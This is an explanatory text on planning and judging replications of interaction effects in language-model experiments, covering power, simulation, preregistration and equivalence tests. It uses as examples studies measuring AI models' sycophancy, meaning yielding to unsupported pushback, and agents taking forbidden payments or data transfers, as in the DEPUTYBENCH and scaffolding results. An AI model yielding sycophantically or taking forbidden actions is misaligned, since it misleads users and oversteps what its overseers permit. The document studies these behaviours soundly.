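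None of this is possible if the company has withdrawn the model. The researcher can still re-grade saved responses, which tests the judge and the parser but not the model. If a large enough study of the model's successor finds no interaction, then the original finding doesn't extend to the successor, but it may still have been true of the original model.

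## How to plan a replication and judge its result

A replication needs new items, a procedure fixed in advance, and a sample large enough to detect any interaction that would matter. For the invented pilot, that sample is about nine times the size calculated from the pilot's estimate. Rerunning a pilot's items can help explain why a replication failed, but it can't substitute for a replication.

### One interaction, one scale and a smallest effect of interest

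The researcher first writes down one interaction and its direction, in this case that pushback raises the rate of unsupported yielding more under prompt B than under prompt A. Testing a second pattern from the pilot would require a correction for multiple comparisons, and therefore more data. Because the claim has a direction, the researcher could use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer items, but they could not then claim an interaction in the opposite direction, however large. The calculations below use a two-sided test.

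The scale comes next. For a team choosing between two prompts, it is percentage points.

The smallest effect of interest follows from the same decision. Suppose users like prompt B's tone, and the team would drop the prompt only if it added at least 10 wrong answers per 100 objections. If the prompts perform equally well when nobody objects, as they did in the pilot, that is an interaction of 10 percentage points. The team has to choose this figure before seeing the new data, and without basing it on the pilot's estimate. The choice is worth debating, because halving the figure to 5 points would quadruple the number of items needed.

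### What to take from the pilot

A replication large enough to detect the pilot's 30-point interaction may be too small to detect the true one. At the pilot's rates, detecting 30 points with 80 per cent power takes about 76 items per cell. If the true interaction is 10 points, a replication of that size has only about 15 per cent power, so the team would probably miss the interaction and might conclude that prompt B is harmless. Detecting 10 points with the same power takes about 700 items per cell, or 2,800 in all.

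Selection has probably exaggerated the estimate of 30 points, so it is a poor guide. The pilot's variances are more trustworthy, since researchers follow up a pilot because its interaction is striking, regardless of how noisy the data are. The precision of a replication depends on how much responses to the same item vary and how much the interaction varies between items. Neither can be estimated from the invented pilot, because each item appeared in only one cell and received one response. The team could run 20 other items through all four cells, with five samples in each, and use these 400 responses only to estimate the variances. Twenty items give a rough estimate, so it would be prudent to plan for the upper 80 per cent confidence limit of the variance, which makes the sample about 39 per cent larger.

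A pilot can also give a misleading estimate of variance if nearly all its responses are the same. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether AI agents doing office work would refuse payments, data transfers and other actions that company records did not permit. One experiment crossed whether the request named the check the agent had to make with whether the deciding fact took one lookup or had to be pieced together from several records. Before reading any pilot results, Zhao and Lin replaced two of the planned models because they were already close to a perfect score. The remaining models still behaved safely so often that the pilot variance was close to zero, and the preregistered rule called for a single round of runs, but Zhao and Lin ran two.

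Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, checked whether their sample was precise enough without relying on an expected effect. They asked language models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, with 30 simulated participants per condition, each a separate series of requests. To judge whether 30 was enough, they drew random samples of 5 to 60 from an earlier data set and calculated the standard errors at each size. Standard errors with 30 participants were about √2 times those with 60, as theory predicts, but they were already so small that doubling the number of participants would have reduced them by a median of only 0.5 per cent of the quantity being estimated.

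The earlier data came from prompts with missing spaces and no explicit statement that the chance of winning was 50 per cent. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that they didn't test whether the variances were the same under the corrected prompts. The method also measures only the variation between participants who received one wording, so it can't show how many wordings a study needs.

### Simulating power

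For designs more complicated than the invented pilot, simulation is safer than a formula. White, in *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs*, recommends sketching the four expected means, generating artificial data from them many times, and counting how often the interaction is significant. For an experiment on a language model, the steps are:

1. Choose four rates that contain the smallest effect of interest, such as 30 and 35 per cent for prompt A and 30 and 45 per cent for prompt B.
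2. Give each simulated item its own four rates, which vary around these averages as much as the pilot's variances imply.
3. Draw the planned number of responses for each item in each cell.
4. Analyse the artificial data with the code written for the real data.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the share of significant results as the power.
6. Try other numbers of items until the power reaches 80 per cent.

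Running the same program with the interaction set to zero tests the analysis. If more than about 5 per cent of the results are significant, the code is probably treating dependent responses as independent.

White considers it optimistic to expect a second factor to remove an effect completely, because an effect usually has several sources and one new factor is unlikely to eliminate them all. White also suggests basing the expected means on an effect already observed, but after a striking pilot this would build the pilot's exaggeration into the simulation. White's examples use 300 simulations. At that number, an estimated power of 80 per cent has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a larger sample can appear to have less power than a smaller one.

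### Ways of choosing the number of items

The table compares several methods for the invented pilot, with separate items in each cell and one response per item.

| Method | Items per cell | Power if the true interaction is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's estimate, 30 points | 76 | 15% |
| 2.5 times the pilot's sample | 125 | 22% |
| Lower end of the pilot's 60% interval, 19 points | 193 | 32% |
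| 95% interval of ±10 points | 336 | 50% |
| Smallest effect of interest, 10 points | 686 | 80% |
| The same, with two planned looks | 346 or 692 | 80% |
| 95% interval of ±5 points | 1,345 | 98% |
| Lower end of the pilot's 95% interval, 4 points | 4,140 | above 99% |

Simonsohn's 2.5-times rule has a different purpose from the others. If there is no effect, a replication 2.5 times as large as the original has about 80 per cent power to show that any effect is smaller than one the original had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting. In the invented pilot, that threshold is an interaction of 20 points. The rule is good for showing that a pilot was too small to support its claim, but it is less useful to a team that cares about an interaction of 10 points. If the true interaction is 10 points, a replication with 125 items per cell detects it 22 per cent of the time, shows that it is below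 20 points 33 per cent of the time, and does neither 45 per cent of the time.

Rules that set a replication's sample size as a multiple of the original study's ignore what that study found. White dislikes them for this reason, but ignoring the finding is an advantage when selection has distorted it.

Using the lower end of the pilot's confidence interval allows for some of the pilot's uncertainty, but not for selection. The resulting sample size also depends heavily on which interval the researcher uses. A 60 per cent interval gives 193 items per cell and a 95 per cent interval gives 4,140. The method is unstable when the pilot's result is barely significant. If the pilot's estimate had been 27 points instead of 30, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval would have been about 1 point, and the replication would have needed roughly 60,000 items per cell.

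A precision target specifies how wide the final interval should be, without assuming an effect size. Zhao and Lin aimed for intervals of 5 points either side of their estimates and achieved 2.7 to 2.9. This approach suits a study meant to estimate an interaction whatever its size. The natural basis for the target is the smallest effect of interest. An interval of ±10 points is too wide to distinguish an interaction of 10 points from none, so a team interested in an effect that small would want a narrower one.

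### Planned looks at the data

A sequential design lets the researcher stop early if the evidence is already strong, but stopping at the first result significant at the 0.05 level produces too many false positives. If there is no interaction and the researcher tests at that level at five equally spaced points in data collection, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent.

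Checking interim results can create false impressions even when it doesn't lead to early stopping. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored memories would help different models interpret them the same way. One change removed ambiguity, and another stated the user's emotions explicitly. The researchers checked the running averages after 14, 19, 33, 43 and 108 memories. In the smaller samples, removing ambiguity seemed to improve agreement about facts, while stating emotions seemed to have little effect or to be harmful. In the final data, the improvement in agreement about facts was indistinguishable from zero and the most promising result was for agreement about emotions, so a team that stopped at 43 memories would have reached a different conclusion.

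A sequential design avoids inflating the false-positive rate by setting stricter thresholds in advance. In O'Brien and Fleming's version with two looks, the result must be 2.80 standard errors from zero halfway through or 1.98 at the end. For the invented experiment, this design needs at most 692 items per cell, less than 1 per cent more than without the early look. If the interaction is 30 points, as the pilot found, the replication will almost certainly stop at 346 items per cell. If it is 10 points, the replication will stop early about a fifth of the time and use 619 items per cell on average.

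Early stopping reintroduces some selection, because the estimate has to exceed 14 points to pass the first threshold. If the true interaction is 10 points, a replication that stops there will exaggerate it by at least 40 per cent. The researcher should also decide in advance whether to stop if the first look shows that the interaction is almost certainly too small to matter. The design saves the most money if the team writes the second half of the items only when it needs them, to the same specification as the first half.

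### Dividing the budget between items and samples

Putting every item through all four cells can greatly reduce the number of new items. Suppose that half of the variance within each cell comes from randomness in the responses, and that the items' own interactions have a standard deviation of 30 points. By the variance formula for crossed items, the cheapest number of samples per item in each cell is:

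K = (σ_w / τ) × √(cost of an item / cost of a response)

Here τ is 30 points, as above, and σ_w, the standard deviation of responses to the same item, is about 33 points. We assume that writing and checking an item costs $5, and that generating and scoring a response costs $0.05 with a judge model or $1 with a human reader. The table shows what it would take to detect an interaction of 10 points with 80 per cent power.

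| Samples per item in each cell | Items | Responses | Cost with a judge model | Cost with human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 414 | 1,656 | $2,153 | $3,726 |
| 3 | 185 | 2,220 | $1,036 | $3,145 |
| 5 | 140 | 2,800 | $840 | $3,500 |
| 11 | 102 | 4,488 | $734 | $4,998 |
| 50 | 78 | 15,600 | $1,170 | $15,990 |

With separate items in every cell and a judge model, reaching the same power would take 2,744 items and cost nearly $14,000. Crossing the items therefore saves far more than any adjustment to the number of samples. The best number of samples is about 11 with a cheap judge model, but only two or three with human readers. However many samples are taken, at least 71 items are needed to average out the differences between the items' interactions.

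These figures depend on the assumed value of τ. If prompt B's effect varies more between topics than expected, the replication will be less precise than planned. When in doubt, adding more items is better than adding more samples.

### New items and a fixed procedure

The new items should follow the same specification as the pilot's, so that both sets come from the same population. Ideally, the people who write them don't know which pilot items produced the interaction. Varying the wording of the pushback lets the researcher test a claim about objections in general, not just about one sentence. Zhao and Lin fixed their 29 items before running any of the tested models on them. But they derived the items from tasks in an earlier benchmark, which they acknowledge is weaker than having someone else write new ones.

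The researcher then fixes in advance every choice that could change the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for recording these choices publicly. Researchers use it to state the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, and the rules for refusals and unusable responses. They also state the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

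Leaving these choices open is dangerous, as Vaccaro showed by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with different system prompts, questions, anchors, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers. Results across the 2,430 combinations ranged from reversed anchoring to stronger anchoring than people usually show. Someone who picked combinations after seeing the results could have reported almost any conclusion, including one that appeared to hold across three unrelated models.

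A researcher could still try many versions and preregister only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. The answers depend on the researcher's honesty, but they are on record and could later be checked against saved outputs. Trying 15 prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should then expect the pilot's estimate to be exaggerated, which is another reason to keep the pilot's data out of the final test.

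Some decisions have to wait for data. In the invented replication, the model might give way on nearly every question, which would leave no room for an interaction. The template allows such decisions if the researcher writes the rule in advance. For example, the researcher could plan to switch to a reserve set of questions if the overall rate in the first 50 conversations is above 90 per cent. A rule based on the overall rate is safe because the researcher can apply it without comparing the four cells.

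A preregistered experiment can still fail to measure what its author intended. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on their own and inside scaffolds, meaning software that adds steps such as dividing a task between several copies of a model. After registering the study, Gringras realised that the questions meant to measure sycophancy measured factual recall. He added a different sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a control. The main results then raised the possibility that one scaffold had lowered the safety scores by changing the question format, not by making the models less safe. He designed another experiment to test this and fixed its design before collecting data, but labelled it exploratory because the earlier results had prompted it.

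### Saying in advance what would count as failure

A preregistration should include the results that would lead the researcher to abandon the claim. Kwon (2026) did this in *Explicit, Not Longer*, a study of how AI memory systems shorten notes. The study compared two ways of marking a claim as unconfirmed, a labelled field and a remark in brackets, and measured how often the warning survived.

The first version used ten claims about office work. Its results suggested that the labelled field helped the Claude Haiku and Opus models but not the Sonnet models, which is an interaction between format and model. With 60 claims, the field improved survival by 15.8 percentage points in Haiku 4.5 and 15.3 points in Sonnet 4.5, so the interaction had disappeared.

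Kwon saw that he could have favoured claims that worked, because he had written 50 of the 60 after learning that the first ten showed no clear effect. So he wrote 60 more and published rules for judging the result before running the test on Haiku. If the direction of the effect across claims was not significant, he would describe the effect as not shown. If the average effect was below 8 or above 25 points, he would report that his prediction of its size had failed. He also ruled out adding compression levels, ways of marking the claims or repetitions afterwards.

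The improvement on the new claims was 15.6 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 20.0. The labelled field did better on 38 claims and worse on one. The rule was strict enough to be informative, because a true improvement of 5 points would have produced an estimate below 8 about nine times in ten. But Kwon wrote both sets of claims, and the replication tested only the main effect in one model, so it did not retest whether Haiku and Sonnet differ.

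### Comparing the replication with the pilot

A common criterion for success is a significant result in the same direction as the pilot's. Whether a replication meets it depends too much on the replication's size. If there were a real interaction of 10 points, about 85 per cent of replications with 76 items per cell would fail, compared with about 20 per cent of those with 700.

Another approach is to test whether the two estimates differ. Suppose the replication has 700 items per cell, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, and finds an interaction of 9 points. The difference from the pilot is 21 points with a standard error of √(13.2² + 3.5²) ≈ 13.7, so the p-value is about 0.13. This result does not confirm the pilot, because the pilot was so imprecise that any replication estimate between about 3 and 57 points would be compatible with it.

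A significant difference between the pilot and the replication is also hard to interpret, because the test assumes that nobody selected the pilot for its result. If both runs measured the same true interaction of 10 points, a pilot that reached significance in the expected direction would differ significantly from its replication about 22 per cent of the time instead of 5. The team might then waste effort looking for a change in the model or pipeline. The comparison is more useful when the first run was large and would have been reported whatever its result.

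Pooling the pilot and the replication uses all the data but carries the pilot's selection bias into the final estimate. Suppose the replication with 700 items per cell finds an interaction of 6 points, which isn't significant (p = 0.09). Adding the pilot's data raises the estimate to 7.6 points and lowers the p-value to 0.03. The change comes entirely from the pilot's data, which the team followed up because they looked striking.

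Pooling the pilot's data with the replication's biases the estimate, and the bias is larger when the replication is small. If there is no interaction, pilots that find a significant positive one overestimate it by about 31 points on average. Adding such a pilot to a replication with 700 items per cell inflates the pooled estimate by about 2 points, compared with about 12 points for a replication with 76 items per cell. With the smaller replication, the pooled result would be significant more than a quarter of the time, even though there is no interaction. The main conclusion should therefore rest on the new data alone. A pooled estimate can still be useful if the researcher reports it separately and corrects it for selection.

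### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can show that an interaction is too small to matter. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level, of whether the interaction is below the smallest effect of interest and whether it is above the negative of that value. If both are significant, the researcher can conclude that the interaction is too small to matter. This happens when its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. The table shows four possible results of the hypothetical replication with 700 items per cell and limits of ±10 points.

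| Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 17 to 31 | 18 to 30 | The interaction is larger than 10 points |
| 9 points | 2 to 16 | 3 to 15 | There is an interaction, but it may be too small to matter |
| 5 points | −2 to 12 | −1 to 11 | Unresolved |
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | −5 to 7 | Any interaction is smaller than 10 points |

If there is no interaction, this replication has about a 76 per cent chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that to 80 per cent would take 750 items per cell. With 76 items per cell, the 90 per cent interval would extend 18 points either side of the estimate, so the replication could not establish equivalence even if the estimate were exactly zero. A team that wants to conclude that prompt B is harmless therefore has to plan from the start for enough items to test equivalence.

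A result can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. Gringras collected 60,112 scored responses and set equivalence limits of ±2 points, having decided that differences within that range were too small to matter. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The sample was large enough for both reductions to be statistically significant, even though both were within the limits.

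Equivalence on average does not imply equivalence for every model. Zhao and Lin tested whether changing irrelevant details, such as names and the order of records, affected how often agents handled both permitted and forbidden requests correctly. The average change across six models was −1.0 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −3.3 to 1.3, well within their equivalence limits of ±5 points. Only one of the six models met those limits individually, and another model's score fell by 5.4 points.

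Averaging across models can hide effects that are imprecise or that go in opposite directions. The third scaffold in Gringras's study lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points in Llama 4. A replication should therefore specify whether its claim is about one named model, every model tested, or their average.

Equivalence can also be too easy to show when behaviour has little room to change. In Zhao and Lin's experiment on requests and records, the interaction was −2.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.9 to 0.9. This is good evidence against an average interaction of more than 5 points. However, four of the six models almost never took a forbidden action, so they could hardly have shown an interaction. Seed 2.1 Turbo took the most forbidden actions, and its published rates give an interaction of about −7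 points, based on only 58 runs per cell. The result is reassuring about these models on these tasks, but it is weak evidence that there would be no interaction on harder tasks.

### "Absent" and "not detected"

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is absent or that the study was too small to find it. Vadnere and Lonarkar faced this problem in their test of ambiguous memories, which scored agreement between models from 0 to 1. Across 172 memories, removing ambiguity raised the average score by 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. They estimated that the study had 80 per cent power to detect an improvement of about 0.033, between three and four times what they observed. They correctly concluded that the data could not distinguish a small benefit from none.

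Detecting an improvement of 0.009 would take an estimated 10 to 15 times as many memories, but 0.009 is a poor target for the next study because the true improvement could easily be zero. A better target is the smallest improvement that would be useful. The 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.011 to 0.029. If rewriting memories is only worthwhile for an improvement of at least 0.05, the data already show that the benefit is too small. If 0.02 would be enough, the question is still open, and answering it would take about three times as many memories.

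In the study's best result, the full rewriting raised agreement about emotions by 0.050 (p = 0.010), but the increase was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. Vadnere and Lonarkar call it exploratory and recommend a preregistered follow-up, which is the right response to a promising pilot result.

### Whether such samples are wasteful

A question about two system prompts sometimes doesn't need 2,800 items. If only an interaction of 30 points would change the decision, 76 items per cell are enough. If the team could use prompt A without any drawback, it may not need a replication at all. Even a replication too small to be decisive on its own adds information. Nine runs with 76 items per cell give about as much information as one run with 686, as long as the researchers report and combine all nine.

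The team can also use a smaller sample without losing power. Testing every item in every condition reduces the number needed from about 2,750 to between 100 and 200 in the example above, and a planned early look could halve the sample if the pilot's estimate was right. If even that is too expensive, the honest course is to leave the question open and choose a prompt on other grounds.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that preregistration would bring much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the result looks right, and nothing in the published paper will reveal it.

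The one-dollar price also excludes most of the work. Generating 2,800 short responses may cost very little, but someone has to write new questions, check the answers and make sure the scoring is valid. Two security experts spent two weeks checking the outcomes listed as correct for Zhao and Lin's tasks. The benchmark's first scoring program handled only 178 of 284 difficult test cases correctly, and the revised version still got 18 wrong.

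Checking a judge model against people takes more labels than researchers might expect. Kwon labelled 50 stored memories by hand and agreed with the judge on 86 per cent. Replacing the judge's labels with his own changed the estimated benefit by only 0.3 points, but the interval for that change ran from −15.9 to 16.0 points, so 50 labels could not rule out a scoring error as large as the whole effect. Researchers testing an interaction need enough human labels in each of its four cells. The money saved by crossing the items would be well spent on these labels.
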